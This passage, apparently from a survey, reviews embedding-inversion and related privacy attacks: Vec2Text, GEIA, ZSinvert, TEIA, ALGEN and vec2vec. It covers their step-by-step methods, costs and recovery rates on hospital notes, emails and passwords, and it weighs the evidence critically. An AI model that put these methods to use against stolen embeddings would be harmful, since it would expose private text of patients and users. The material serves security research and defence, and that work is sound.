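| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The defense removed some of the information in every case, but the new classifiers still beat guessing. On tweets not used to train the sentiment encoder, the new classifier did even better, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger simulated attackers, higher values of λ and several simulated attackers at once. Some of these helped, but none removed the attribute completely, and with ten simulated attackers the encoder could no longer learn its main task. The race labels came from a model that used the tweet's wording and the author's location, so race was probably easier to infer here than from most text.

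These results are compatible with Song and Raghunathan's. Their attacker had at most 50 labelled sentences per author, while Elazar and Goldberg's had about 160,000 labelled tweets. Adversarial training may protect well against an attacker with few labelled examples but poorly against one with many.

Coavoux and colleagues also tested their defenses with new classifiers. On reviews, adversarial training against gender and age inference lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most one percentage point, though the attacker had already been close to guessing. Hiding which people a news article named worked better but hurt topic prediction more, because the names were closely tied to the topic. On one collection, topic accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.0%.

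Liu and colleagues tried the approach on Llama. They trained the model to hide race in the last token's vector, and new classifiers scored 20.3% and 20.6%, almost exactly the 20% expected from guessing. But they had picked that version of the model from partway through training, and by the end classifiers scored about 23%, roughly the same as for a model trained without the defense. Classifiers using the protected version's averaged vector still scored 27% to 32%. When the researchers applied the defense directly to the averaged vector, classifiers still scored 30.8% on the best version they found. The failure to protect the averaged vector probably matters more than the success with the last token, because many encoders average their token vectors.

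## How much of the original text can be reconstructed

Researchers usually set up embedding inversion as a search. Given a stolen embedding e and an encoder φ, the attacker looks for the text x whose embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here "argmax" means the x with the highest cosine similarity, and x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction. Nobody can try every text, so practical attacks use a language model to propose plausible texts. Most attacks train a model for this purpose, though Zhang and colleagues steer an ordinary one. The attacks also differ in whether they compare their proposals with the stolen embedding, which matters a great deal.

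### Decoding in a single pass

Li and colleagues built GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), which produces whole sentences, whereas earlier attacks recovered only an unordered set of words. It uses GPT-2 as a decoder. GPT-2 normally takes a sequence of token vectors and predicts the next token. In GEIA, the attacker puts the embedding where the first token's vector would go, adding a layer to resize it if its length doesn't match GPT-2's token vectors.

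To train the decoder, the attacker embeds sentences from a similar source and minimises

−Σ log p(wᵢ | e, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Training the decoder raises the probability of each true word wᵢ, given the embedding and the true words before it. During the attack, the decoder gets only the stolen embedding. It predicts a first word, uses that word to help predict the second, and continues until it predicts the end of the sentence.

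Li and colleagues used GEIA to attack five encoders. Depending on the encoder, it recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities in a collection of casual chat and 15% to 18% in sentences from Wikipedia. The earlier attacks recovered less than 3%. One line of chat came from an environmental activist who loved plants and hiking, and a reconstruction read, "I am an environmentalist also. I love plants and have a love for hiking." The wording is wrong, but the reconstruction still reveals the speaker's environmentalism and love of plants and hiking.

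GEIA was worse at exact names. Seven of ten reconstructions of a question about Fresno's population left out the city's name, and most of them used "the city" instead. GEIA can't detect this mistake because it never embeds its finished sentence to compare it with the original embedding. When Morris and colleagues tried a decoder of this kind on 32-token Wikipedia passages, it scored a BLEU of 1 out of 100.

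### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

Vec2Text adds the missing comparison:

1. A model called the inverter takes the stolen embedding e and produces a first guess. The inverter is a fine-tuned version of T5, a language model from Google, and a small network converts e into 16 vectors that T5 can process like words.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, ê.
3. The attacker subtracts one vector from the other. The difference, e − ê, shows how far the guess is from the target and in which direction.
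4. A second T5 model, the corrector, takes e, ê, e − ê and the words of the guess, and produces a revised text.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, for up to 50 rounds in these experiments.

Suppose the original mentions leukaemia and the guess mentions asthma. The difference vector then points roughly from "asthma" towards "leukaemia", and the corrector has to turn that direction into an edit. To train it, Morris and colleagues ran the inverter on millions of known texts, embedded the inverter's guesses, and trained the corrector to produce the true text from each one. Training covers only one correction per text, but an attacker can feed the corrector's output back in as a new guess.

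A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so the full attack uses sequence-level beam search, which keeps several guesses at once. With a width of 8, the corrector produces eight revisions of each of eight guesses. The attacker embeds these revisions, up to 64 in total, and keeps the eight whose embeddings are most similar to e. Fifty rounds take up to 3,200 encoder queries per stolen vector, which would have cost about one cent for 32-token texts at 2023 prices.

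Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence from Wikipedia about the artist Nabo Gass. It gives his date and place of birth, then calls him a German painter and glass artist. The details changed as follows:

| Round | Date of birth | Place | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
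| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first guess had the unusual name right. Round 2 corrected the year and the occupation, and round 3 corrected the day and the town. The only remaining difference was a comma after "August", so the round 3 text contained every fact in the original.

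The attack's accuracy depends mostly on re-embedding each guess. Morris and colleagues trained a second corrector that could edit the text but was not given the embedding of its current guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The initial guess matters much less. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of passages when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

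### What Vec2Text recovered

The headline result is for GTR-base and Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, about two dozen words. Morris and colleagues also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI, using passages from web pages:

| Encoder | Average length in tokens | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 92.0% | 99 | 97.3 |
| ada-002 | 32 | 60.9% | 96 | 83.4 |
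| ada-002 | 81 | 8.0% | 84 | 55.0 |

These results are for the full attack. Without beam search, exact match in the first row falls from 92.0% to 40.6%. In the last row, a token F1 of 84 means that the attack recovered most of the words, even though exact match is low.

The test passages came from the same collections as the training texts, which makes the attacker's job easier. Morris and colleagues also ran a harder and more worrying test on hospital notes. They used a version of MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified notes, in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2Text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names. The inverter's first guess, before correction, contained the full name in only 11% of cases. Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly,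 so a data owner who looked at exact match alone would badly underestimate how many patients an attacker could name.

The errors that remained were often small. In a note about an intubated infant, the reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but left the medical content largely intact. General words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were the easiest to recover, and specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" were among the hardest.

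The attack doesn't take much computing power. Morris and colleagues trained on four NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, and their slowest model took about two days, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. The training only has to be done once for each encoder, so someone who has trained the two models for ada-002 can use them on any ada-002 vector, whoever it was stolen from.

### Repeating the experiments

Seputis and colleagues got 94.0% exact match on the main test, slightly better than the original. Because they reused the released models, their result confirms that those models work but doesn't show that someone else could train equally good ones. *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports a stricter check, in which a newly trained inverter and corrector for GTR-base reached 82%. This lower score is still easily high enough to support the same conclusion about short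 passages.

The results were harder to reproduce on collections that hadn't supplied the training texts. Seputis and colleagues got a BLEU score of 57.7 on short news items, where Morris and colleagues had reported 80.7, and 8.6 on biomedical abstracts instead of 22.8. Some scores matched, and one was higher than the original. Seputis and colleagues suspect from the published logs that Morris and colleagues used unreleased versions of the model that had been trained for longer, and tested some collections on as few as 90 texts. The lower scores are probably the safer guide to what the public models can do, though an attacker who trained a model for longer might get closer to the higher ones.

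Seputis and colleagues' clearest example of Vec2Text's sensitivity to length involves ada-002. Morris and colleagues had trained two pairs of models for it, one on texts of up to 32 tokens and one on texts of up to 128, and released only the second. On 32-token passages, the released pair recovered 4.8% exactly, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased pair. Seputis and colleagues had no clear explanation for the gap. Short length alone can't explain it, because the same 128-token models scored a BLEU of 95 on questions from the website Quora, which average 16 tokens. The reason may be that the Quora questions are complete, whereas the passages were cut off at 32 tokens, even if that was mid-sentence. Few of the training texts would have ended mid-sentence after 32 tokens.

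This sensitivity probably offers little protection. Reconstructions from mismatched models had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the target, compared with 0.99 for the right models. An attacker who doesn't know a text's length could therefore train models for several lengths, run them all, and keep the reconstruction with the highest similarity.

Seputis and colleagues took 3,000 easy, medium and hard passwords from a 2015 leak and embedded each by itself. The ada-002 models exactly recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, without having been trained on passwords. The GTR-base models recovered none, although they got about as many individual tokens right on the easy passwords. The experiment didn't cover passwords inside longer text, such as a support ticket, where real ones are more likely to appear.

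### Commercial encoders in 2026

OpenAI has since brought out newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text for text-embedding-3-small and for Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison, and tested 800 texts in each of five categories. All the texts had 60 to 80 characters, or about a dozen words. The share of exact matches, ignoring capital letters, was:

| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
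|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records, and were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many probably follow a stock pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a decoder could complete with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding, so it's unclear how much of the 47.4% came from guessing. Paraphrasing the general instructions lowered exact match for all three encoders, which is weak evidence that stock phrasing helps the decoder.

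However, the attack used a weak version of Vec2Text, with at most five rounds of correction and no sequence-level beam search. In the original experiments, beam search made exact matches two to six times as common. With beam search and many more rounds, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 66% of the Quora questions, which are of roughly similar length. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker would recover.

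Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, so the ranking of the encoders is less certain than the table suggests. With 800 texts, the 47.4% has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. That can't explain the 33-point gap to GTR-base, but a lucky or unlucky training run could account for some of it. Vector length alone doesn't explain the ranking. OpenAI's vectors have twice as many numbers as GTR-base's, but mistral-embed's are also longer than GTR-base's, and GTR-base had the higher BLEU score of those two on paraphrased instructions, 24.4 against 13.8.

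Training for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, or roughly 310 GPU-hours. That is more than Morris and colleagues needed, but a small company or a university department could still manage it.

### Filling in all the words at once

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs the encoder only beforehand, to embed texts for training, whereas Vec2Text has to query it again for every guess. A model conditioned on the stolen embedding starts with a row of 32 blanks, predicts words for all the positions together, then refines the whole row over eight passes. Each prediction can draw on the words to both sides, while a decoder like GEIA's works from left to right and can't change earlier words. The model has 78 million parameters, about a third as many as each of the Vec2Text models.

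Xiao reports a token accuracy of 81.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent open encoder, and between 75% and 79% for two others. These numbers aren't comparable with the 92% for Vec2Text. They count single tokens, and the share of whole passages without a mistake would be far lower. They are also weak evidence about unseen texts, because Xiao lists them among the training details.

Vec2Text was less exact when its feedback was removed, which is a reason to expect the same of any method that works without feedback. Such a method can't detect a wrong date in a fluent sentence. An attacker who wants the gist of a million stolen vectors quickly may accept these errors.

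### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* extends Vec2Text to a multilingual encoder, multilingual-e5-base, using 32-token texts in four languages. The researchers trained one attack on each language, and another on a mixture of all four, for the case where an attacker doesn't know which language a vector came from:

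| Language of the text | Exact match, trained on that language | Exact match, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| German | 47.4% | 29.6% |
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% |

Not knowing the language reduces the attacker's success surprisingly little in Spanish and French, even though the mixture contained much less text in each language. The low score for English is odd, particularly because English had the most training data. The researchers found no sign that translated text is easier to invert. The same kind of attack recovered 35% of English passages from Wikipedia, so English text isn't inherently safe with this encoder. The choice of test texts may matter as much as the language.

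An attack trained on one language tends to produce text in that language even when the original is in another. *ALGEN* (2025) gives the example of a French phrase about an organic compound that contains only carbon, which was reconstructed as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Exact match would score this as a failure and BLEU would score it close to zero, though nearly all the meaning is there. Translating the output before scoring it corrects for this, and in the multilingual study it raised BLEU from 4.6 to 12.4 for an English-trained attack on French texts. That is still low, so the carbon example is probably better than average.

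In later work, *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) describes inversion attacks on 20 languages in 12 scripts, and *LAGO* (2025) uses similarities between languages to help an attacker who has only a few samples. The amount of computation required is one reason there isn't more research on this. The slowest model in the four-language study took about eight days to train, and the whole study used around 20,000 GPU-hours.

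### Why long passages are harder

Morris and colleagues ran Vec2Text on collections of different lengths, with these results among others:

| Collection | Average length in tokens | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| Short news items | 24 | 80.7 | 92.5 |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 86.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 72.7 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 51.5 |

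The trend is strong, but length isn't the only cause, because the collections also differ in subject and style. The score in the last row makes the attack look more successful than it was, because token F1 includes words like "the" and "of". The inverter's uncorrected first guess already scored 34.8.

Exact match declines partly because a longer text gives the attack more chances to make a mistake. With ada-002, Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly. If every token were equally hard and errors were independent, that would imply an accuracy of about 98.5% per token, and about 28% of 81-token passages would be recovered exactly. The actual figure was 8%, so individual tokens must be harder to recover from the embedding of a longer text, at least for these models.

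A likely reason is that each word has less influence on the vector in a longer text. If an encoder averages its token vectors, one token in 32 supplies about 3% of the average, and one in 300 supplies about 0.3%. (This is only a rough guide, because changing a word also alters its neighbours' vectors.) A wrong word then barely changes the embedding, so the corrector has a smaller difference to use. The results for ada-002 fit this explanation. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions' embeddings were almost identical to the originals after 20 rounds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but only 3% of the reconstructions were exact.

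At these lengths, the vector's size doesn't limit reconstruction. GTR-base's 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, take up 24,576 bits. A 128-token text needs only about 1,900, because picking one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits. *Memory Tokens* (2025) shows that a language model can reproduce a whole text word for word from a single vector optimised for that purpose. Developers don't train encoders for this, however, so exact wording survives mostly as a by-product. Size could become a limit for very long texts. An arbitrary sequence of 8,192 tokens would need about 122,000 bits, while the 1,536 numbers of text-embedding-3-small take up 49,152. Ordinary prose is more predictable, though, and would need far fewer bits.

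A bigger decoder may not help much either. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) reconstructed passages from a language model's internal vector for the last token. This isn't quite a stored text embedding, but it is also a single vector that represents a whole passage. They recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages. Decoders with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well, with word-overlap scores of 0.52 and 0.51. The share of words recovered fell as passages got longer, but the general meaning survived relatively well.

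The best evidence on longer documents comes from medicine. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, worked with summaries of clinical trials that averaged 304 tokens, more than twice the limit of the released Vec2Text models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to take an embedding as part of its input and to reconstruct the summary. To score the results, they embedded each reconstruction and computed its cosine similarity to the original:

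| Attack | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Vec2Text as released | 0.70 |
| Vec2Text with further training on trial summaries of up to 512 tokens | 0.77 |
| Vec2Text as released, with a separate embedding for each section | 0.82 |
| ctELM | 0.87 |

The second row suggests that some of Vec2Text's trouble with long texts comes from its training rather than from the embeddings. But the 0.87 score measures similarity of meaning and doesn't imply that the exact wording was recovered. Vec2Text's first guesses for GTR-base had an average similarity of 0.91, and none of them was exact, though similarities from different encoders aren't strictly comparable. A reconstruction with the right drug and disease but the wrong number of patients could score well. If the same holds for patient letters, someone who steals the embedding of a full-page letter would probably learn what it was about but might not get a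 correct telephone number.

The third row matters more for anyone running a vector database. With one vector per section, even the released Vec2Text models beat the version trained specially for long texts. An operator who splits documents into 32-token chunks turns a ten-page letter into roughly 200 texts, each about the length at which Vec2Text works best. The protection from length therefore depends on the length of the chunk, not the document.

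Some newer search systems treat each page as an image, divide it into small squares and store a vector for each square, which comes to about a thousand vectors per page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked one such system in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*. Each vector in that system has 320 numbers, so a page takes up around 320,000 numbers, compared with 1,536 for text-embedding-3-small. The researchers trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors, then ran text-recognition software on the result. This process recovered 47% of the words and 45% of the sensitive ones, which they define as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms.

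The redrawn pages were also good enough to identify their originals. When Liu, Zhang and Xiao used each one as a search query against 19,252 stored pages, the original came first 98.4% of the time. The attack was less successful on a second system, which scans pages at a lower resolution and for which they had fewer training pages. The original still came first 70.2% of the time there, but the attack recovered fewer words than taking the most similar page from the training collection did.

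## What access an attacker needs

The best-known inversion attacks require the attacker to know which encoder produced the vectors and to query it millions of times, which is one argument against worrying about inversion. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), which proposes a way to protect stored documents, describes GEIA and Vec2Text as assuming access to both the encoder and the embeddings. Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on about five million pairs of texts and embeddings.

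An attacker can meet even Vec2Text's access requirement fairly easily. The millions of queries go into training, in which the attacker embeds texts of their own choosing and so looks like an ordinary customer to the encoder's provider. These queries cost only about $35 in 2023. If the encoder is free to download, like GTR-base, the attacker can run it on their own computer, where nobody can count or limit the queries. The attack needs far fewer queries after training, and Elaasar and Lopes saved some of those by stopping once the cosine similarity was no longer improving.

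The argument that embeddings protect private text is stronger when the encoder is private or the attacker doesn't know which encoder was used. Newer attacks have removed the need for encoder access and for this knowledge one by one, though they mostly recover less of the text.

### Searching with a language model

ZSinvert, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, still queries the encoder but needs no inverter trained for it. It has three stages:

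1. A language model starts from an open-ended prompt and proposes possible next tokens. The attacker embeds each partial text and keeps the ones most similar to the stolen vector, until they add up to a rough draft.
2. The language model paraphrases the draft, and the attacker steers the new wording in the same way. The attacker can repeat this stage to get closer.
3. A separate correction model takes several of the resulting drafts and turns them into one text.

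The correction model uses neither the stolen vector nor the target encoder. The attacker trains it in advance on drafts made with a local encoder and can then use it on drafts for any other encoder, including one released later.

ZSinvert mainly reduces the preparation an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues keep 30 partial texts at a time and try 30 next tokens for each, so every token of output takes up to 900 encoder queries. One pass over a 32-token text would take up to 28,800 queries, or about one cent at OpenAI's price for text-embedding-3-small. A trained Vec2Text needs up to 3,200 queries per text. An attacker with more than a few hundred stolen vectors would send fewer queries in total, including those used for training, by training Vec2Text first.

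On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, ZSinvert scored a token F1 of roughly 50 to 60 with the correction stage. Vec2Text reached 86 on web passages, though under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues also attacked emails from Enron, a defunct energy company whose internal mail is public. Without the correction stage, token F1 on these emails ranged from 22 to 64. GPT-4 classified 82% to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, as leaking some information about the original email.

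A yes from GPT-4 could mean that the reconstruction contains somebody's salary, or only that both texts are about a meeting. The test also has no control. Two unrelated emails from the same company often share names and subjects, so GPT-4 would probably answer yes for some mismatched pairs too. If it did so for half of them, a result of 85% would mean much less than if it did so for 2%. Zhang and colleagues don't report that rate or the number of emails they tested. GPT-4 also had the original for comparison, whereas a thief has only the reconstruction and can't tell which details are right. The test is decent evidence that the reconstructions are usually related to the emails, but it doesn't measure how often a secret would get out.

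Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, try to avoid the large number of queries that this kind of search takes. In their attack, too, a language model proposes sentences, and the attacker needs no training and no leaked texts. The difference is in how the attacker scores the proposals. Embedding some of them with both the target encoder and a local one produces pairs of vectors, vᵢ from the target and aᵢ from the local encoder. The attacker then looks for the matrix W that minimises

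Σ ‖vᵢ − aᵢW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term makes W convert local vectors into target vectors. The second keeps the entries of W small to prevent overfitting to a handful of pairs. With W, the attacker can estimate how the target encoder would embed a new sentence without sending the sentence to it, and can update W as more pairs come in. Kim and colleagues designed the attack for text from subject areas where the attacker has no examples, because they consider earlier methods ineffective there.

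### Identifying the encoder

ZSinvert and Zero2Text need access to the encoder that produced the stolen vectors, but an attacker can often work out which encoder that was. The vectors' number of dimensions rules out many candidates. An attacker who also has one leaked text and its embedding may be able to identify the encoder by embedding the text with each remaining candidate and checking which one reproduces the vector.

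An outsider can do without the vectors too, using the embedding inference attack by Raelijohn and colleagues. The attacker sends questions to the search system, runs the same questions through each candidate encoder on a copy of the documents, and compares the returned documents using the Jaccard index:

J = |S ∩ C| / |S ∪ C|

S is the set of documents the real system returns, and C is the set the candidate returns. If S contains documents 1, 2 and 3 and C contains 1, 2 and 4, two of the four distinct documents are in both sets, so J = 0.5. A candidate is eliminated if J is below 1.

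The researchers tested 13 open encoders in this way, using 7,433 questions written by a language model. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions were each enough to tell the right encoder from the others. When it returned five, the number rose to 4,547. All eleven random strings they tried, such as "fsaduifhsdaifnjklsdan", also worked. No document is a good match for gibberish, so different encoders return different documents.

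The attack still works if the system reorders its results with a second model before returning them. Hiding results below a minimum similarity helps much more. At a threshold of 0.6, only 194 of the questions still worked. But the threshold can also ruin the search. For one encoder, LaBSE, it cut the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 2%.

The attack also requires a copy of the documents, which limits what it threatens. Raelijohn and colleagues consider systems that search public material, such as medical journals or homework help, where the private text is what users type. A clinic's notes aren't public, so an outsider couldn't run the comparison on them. The researchers didn't test closed commercial encoders.

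### Using leaked pairs instead of queries

Sometimes the attacker can't query the encoder at all, for example because a hospital runs its own. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, assume that this attacker has a few thousand leaked texts together with their embeddings. Their attack, TEIA, uses the leaked pairs to build a substitute encoder:

1. The attacker takes any public encoder and adds an adapter, a small layer that converts its vectors to the length of the stolen ones.
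2. The attacker trains the adapter on the leaked pairs.
3. The attacker embeds a large amount of other text with the substitute and trains a decoder to turn the vectors back into text.
4. The attacker runs the decoder on the stolen vectors.

Step 2 trains the substitute to give each leaked text nearly the same vector as the real encoder did, and to preserve how similar the leaked texts are to each other. If φ is the real encoder, φ̂ is the substitute, and qᵢⱼ and q̂ᵢⱼ are their respective cosine similarities for texts i and j, the adapter minimises the average of (φ̂(x) − φ(x))² plus the average of (q̂ᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)². Huang and colleagues also train a network to distinguish substitute vectors from real ones, and train the substitute to produce vectors that this network misclassifies as real.

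They report ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "Maria Lopez still suffers from asthma" would score 83 against the same sentence with "leukaemia" in place of "asthma", because five of the six words match in order. With 8,000 leaked pairs, TEIA scored between 13 and 22 against OpenAI's ada-002, depending on the text collection. A GEIA-style decoder trained only on the leaked pairs scored 6 to 14. Both methods reconstructed the text poorly. TEIA did worst on news articles, which had the longest sentences.

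The number of leaked pairs matters more than knowing the encoder. With 2,000 pairs, the attack was about half as effective as one using the real encoder. With 8,000 it was more than 70% as effective, and with 16,000 it was about equally effective. Building the substitute encoder from the same model that produced the stolen vectors made almost no difference.

The results on hospital notes look much worse for patients. Huang and colleagues attacked the first sentences of notes from MIMIC-III, with 4,000 leaked pairs, and counted how many details they recovered:

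| Detail | TEIA | Decoder trained only on leaked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 99% | 8% |
| Sex | 99% | 95% |
| Disease | 79% | 19% |
| Symptom | 79% | 22% |
| Medical history | 65% | 17% |

The simpler decoder recovered the patient's sex almost as often as TEIA did, so we can learn little about TEIA from that row. The other rows are alarming, but they are hard to reconcile with the low ROUGE-L scores on other text. The published reconstructions are almost word for word. In one, "a history of cardiomyopathy" became "a past of cardiomyopathy", while the patient's age and a percentage later in the sentence were correct.

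This is probably partly because these sentences follow a formula, usually giving an age, a sex, a history and a complaint. Some of the leaked and attacked notes may also have overlapped, since a hospital database can easily contain several notes on one patient with the same opening sentence. Huang and colleagues enlarged the leaked set with altered copies of its texts, and their published reconstructions look a lot like such copies, each differing from its original by only one or two synonyms. If the decoder had memorised sentences from the leaked set, the percentages would overstate the danger to patients who don't appear in it.

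*ALGEN* describes an attack that needs fewer pairs because it learns only a linear map. The attacker trains a decoder once for their own encoder, using 150,000 public texts, which takes about three hours on one graphics card. They then embed the leaked texts with that encoder. If the rows of V are the leaked vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's own embeddings of the same texts, the matrix that best converts one into the other is

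W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

The attacker finds the matrix W by ordinary least squares, which takes one calculation and no training. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in each vector, the inverse used in that calculation doesn't exist, and the standard replacement, the pseudo-inverse, gives the smallest matrix that fits. The attacker then multiplies each stolen vector by W and passes the result to the decoder. The same decoder works for any target encoder.

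With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN's ROUGE-L scores were between 38 and 46 for six encoders, including 41 for both OpenAI encoders tested. Better alignment wouldn't have helped much, because the decoder scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings. With as few as 30 pairs, scores were above 20. Vec2Text stayed below 20 when trained on the same 1,000 pairs.

The paper's own formula casts doubt on its claim that a single leaked pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack. With one pair (v, a), the formula turns any stolen vector u into (u·v / ‖v‖²)a. The part in brackets is a single number, so every stolen vector becomes a longer, shorter or reversed copy of a. This gives the decoder almost no information about which text to reconstruct. The attack's ROUGE-L score was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, and the gap may come mostly from phrases that many texts share.

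ALGEN is also weak on names. Its F1 was 20 to 24 for named entities, 11 to 15 for dates and 28 to 34 for organisations. ROUGE-L fell by about a quarter when the researchers attacked a kind of text they had not trained the decoder on. An attacker would learn roughly what many of the texts were about, but could rarely rely on a name or date.

An attacker who can query the encoder can use ALGEN without a leak, since a thousand queries produce a thousand text-embedding pairs. Recovering the gist therefore takes several thousand times fewer queries than the millions supposedly required, and query limits would hardly hinder the attack.

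Other researchers have described ALGEN's requirements inconsistently. Raelijohn and colleagues list it as needing only leaked vectors, not their texts, but the attacker needs the texts to compute A. Xiao lists it among attacks that repeatedly query the target encoder while reconstructing a text, which ALGEN doesn't do.

### Using only the vectors

Raelijohn and colleagues' comparison of attacks leaves out vec2vec, which needs neither access to the encoder nor leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris introduced vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

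In one scenario, a thief has a large collection of vectors from an unknown encoder and knows only that they represent, say, English text. The thief can also freely query a different encoder. The thief tries to translate the stolen vectors into those the second encoder would have produced for the same text, which would make other attacks possible.

This could work only if encoders arrange meanings in similar ways. Two encoders may give "My knee hurts" completely different numbers, but both should place it near "Pain in the knee joint" and far from a sentence about trains. Jha and colleagues conjecture that encoders trained for the same purpose converge on one underlying arrangement, and that a network can learn to translate between their embeddings without seeing the same text embedded by both.

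The translator has three parts. An input adapter for each encoder converts its vectors into a shared format, a common network processes them, and an output adapter converts them into the vectors of either encoder. To translate a stolen vector x, the thief uses the input adapter for the unknown encoder and the output adapter for the known one. Call this translation F, and the translation in the opposite direction G. Training combines four requirements:

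- **Adversarial loss.** Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the translated collection as a whole resemble real output from the known encoder.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector that passes through the shared format and back to its own encoder's format should come out nearly unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** Translating a vector there and back should return the original, so the translator minimises ‖G(F(x)) − x‖².
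- **Preserved distances.** Vectors that are close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

The adversarial loss isn't enough by itself. A translator could send every sentence about knees to where sentences about trains belong, and the whole collection might still look genuine. In a test on one pair of encoders, removing either cycle consistency or the preserved distances reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

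They measured matches by translating a vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the known encoder's embedding of the same text. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. They trained the translators on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, then tested them on more text of that kind and on medical records. These are some of the results:

| Unknown encoder | Known encoder | Matches, Wikipedia-based text | Matches, medical records |
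|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% |
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 60% |
| Granite | GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 1% |
| E5 | GTR | 82% | 1% |

The first row isn't much of an achievement, because GTE and Stella are both built on the language model BERT, and their vectors matched perfectly without translation. The other pairs in the table had essentially no matches without translation. With translation, their results on Wikipedia-based text are impressive, but some pairs lose most of that accuracy on medical records.

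A translated vector can reveal something even when its closest match is wrong. Jha and colleagues compared each translated medical record with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether at least one of the ten closest was correct. For pairs of encoders built on different language models, this succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, depending on the pair. The rate was 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with the right encoder. When they chose one of 19 topics for a tweet, translated vectors did about as well as vectors from the right encoder, though both were correct for only about a quarter to a third of tweets.

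The researchers also ran ZSinvert on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders, the language model GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions leaked information from 40 of the 50 emails (80%). This yes-or-no test has the same weaknesses as the earlier one, and with only 50 emails the sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way. The reconstruction of an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" mentioned complaints by "NROn" employees. A reader could guess the company and the subject from that, but not much more.

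The attacker needs many vectors. In a test with GTE as the unknown encoder, 10,000 stolen vectors gave 1% correct matches, 50,000 gave 81%, and a million gave 92%. A clinic with one vector for each of 10,000 notes might therefore be safe from this version of the attack. If documents are split into chunks, however, and a ten-page letter becomes 200 of them, 250 letters produce 50,000 vectors.

Training is also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained translators between unrelated encoders from 15 random starting points, only three reached 80% correct matches in the time allowed. At that rate, a thief would need five attempts on average, and a full training run took one to seven days on a graphics card. The thief would also struggle to tell which attempt had worked, because checking the matches requires the pairs they don't have.

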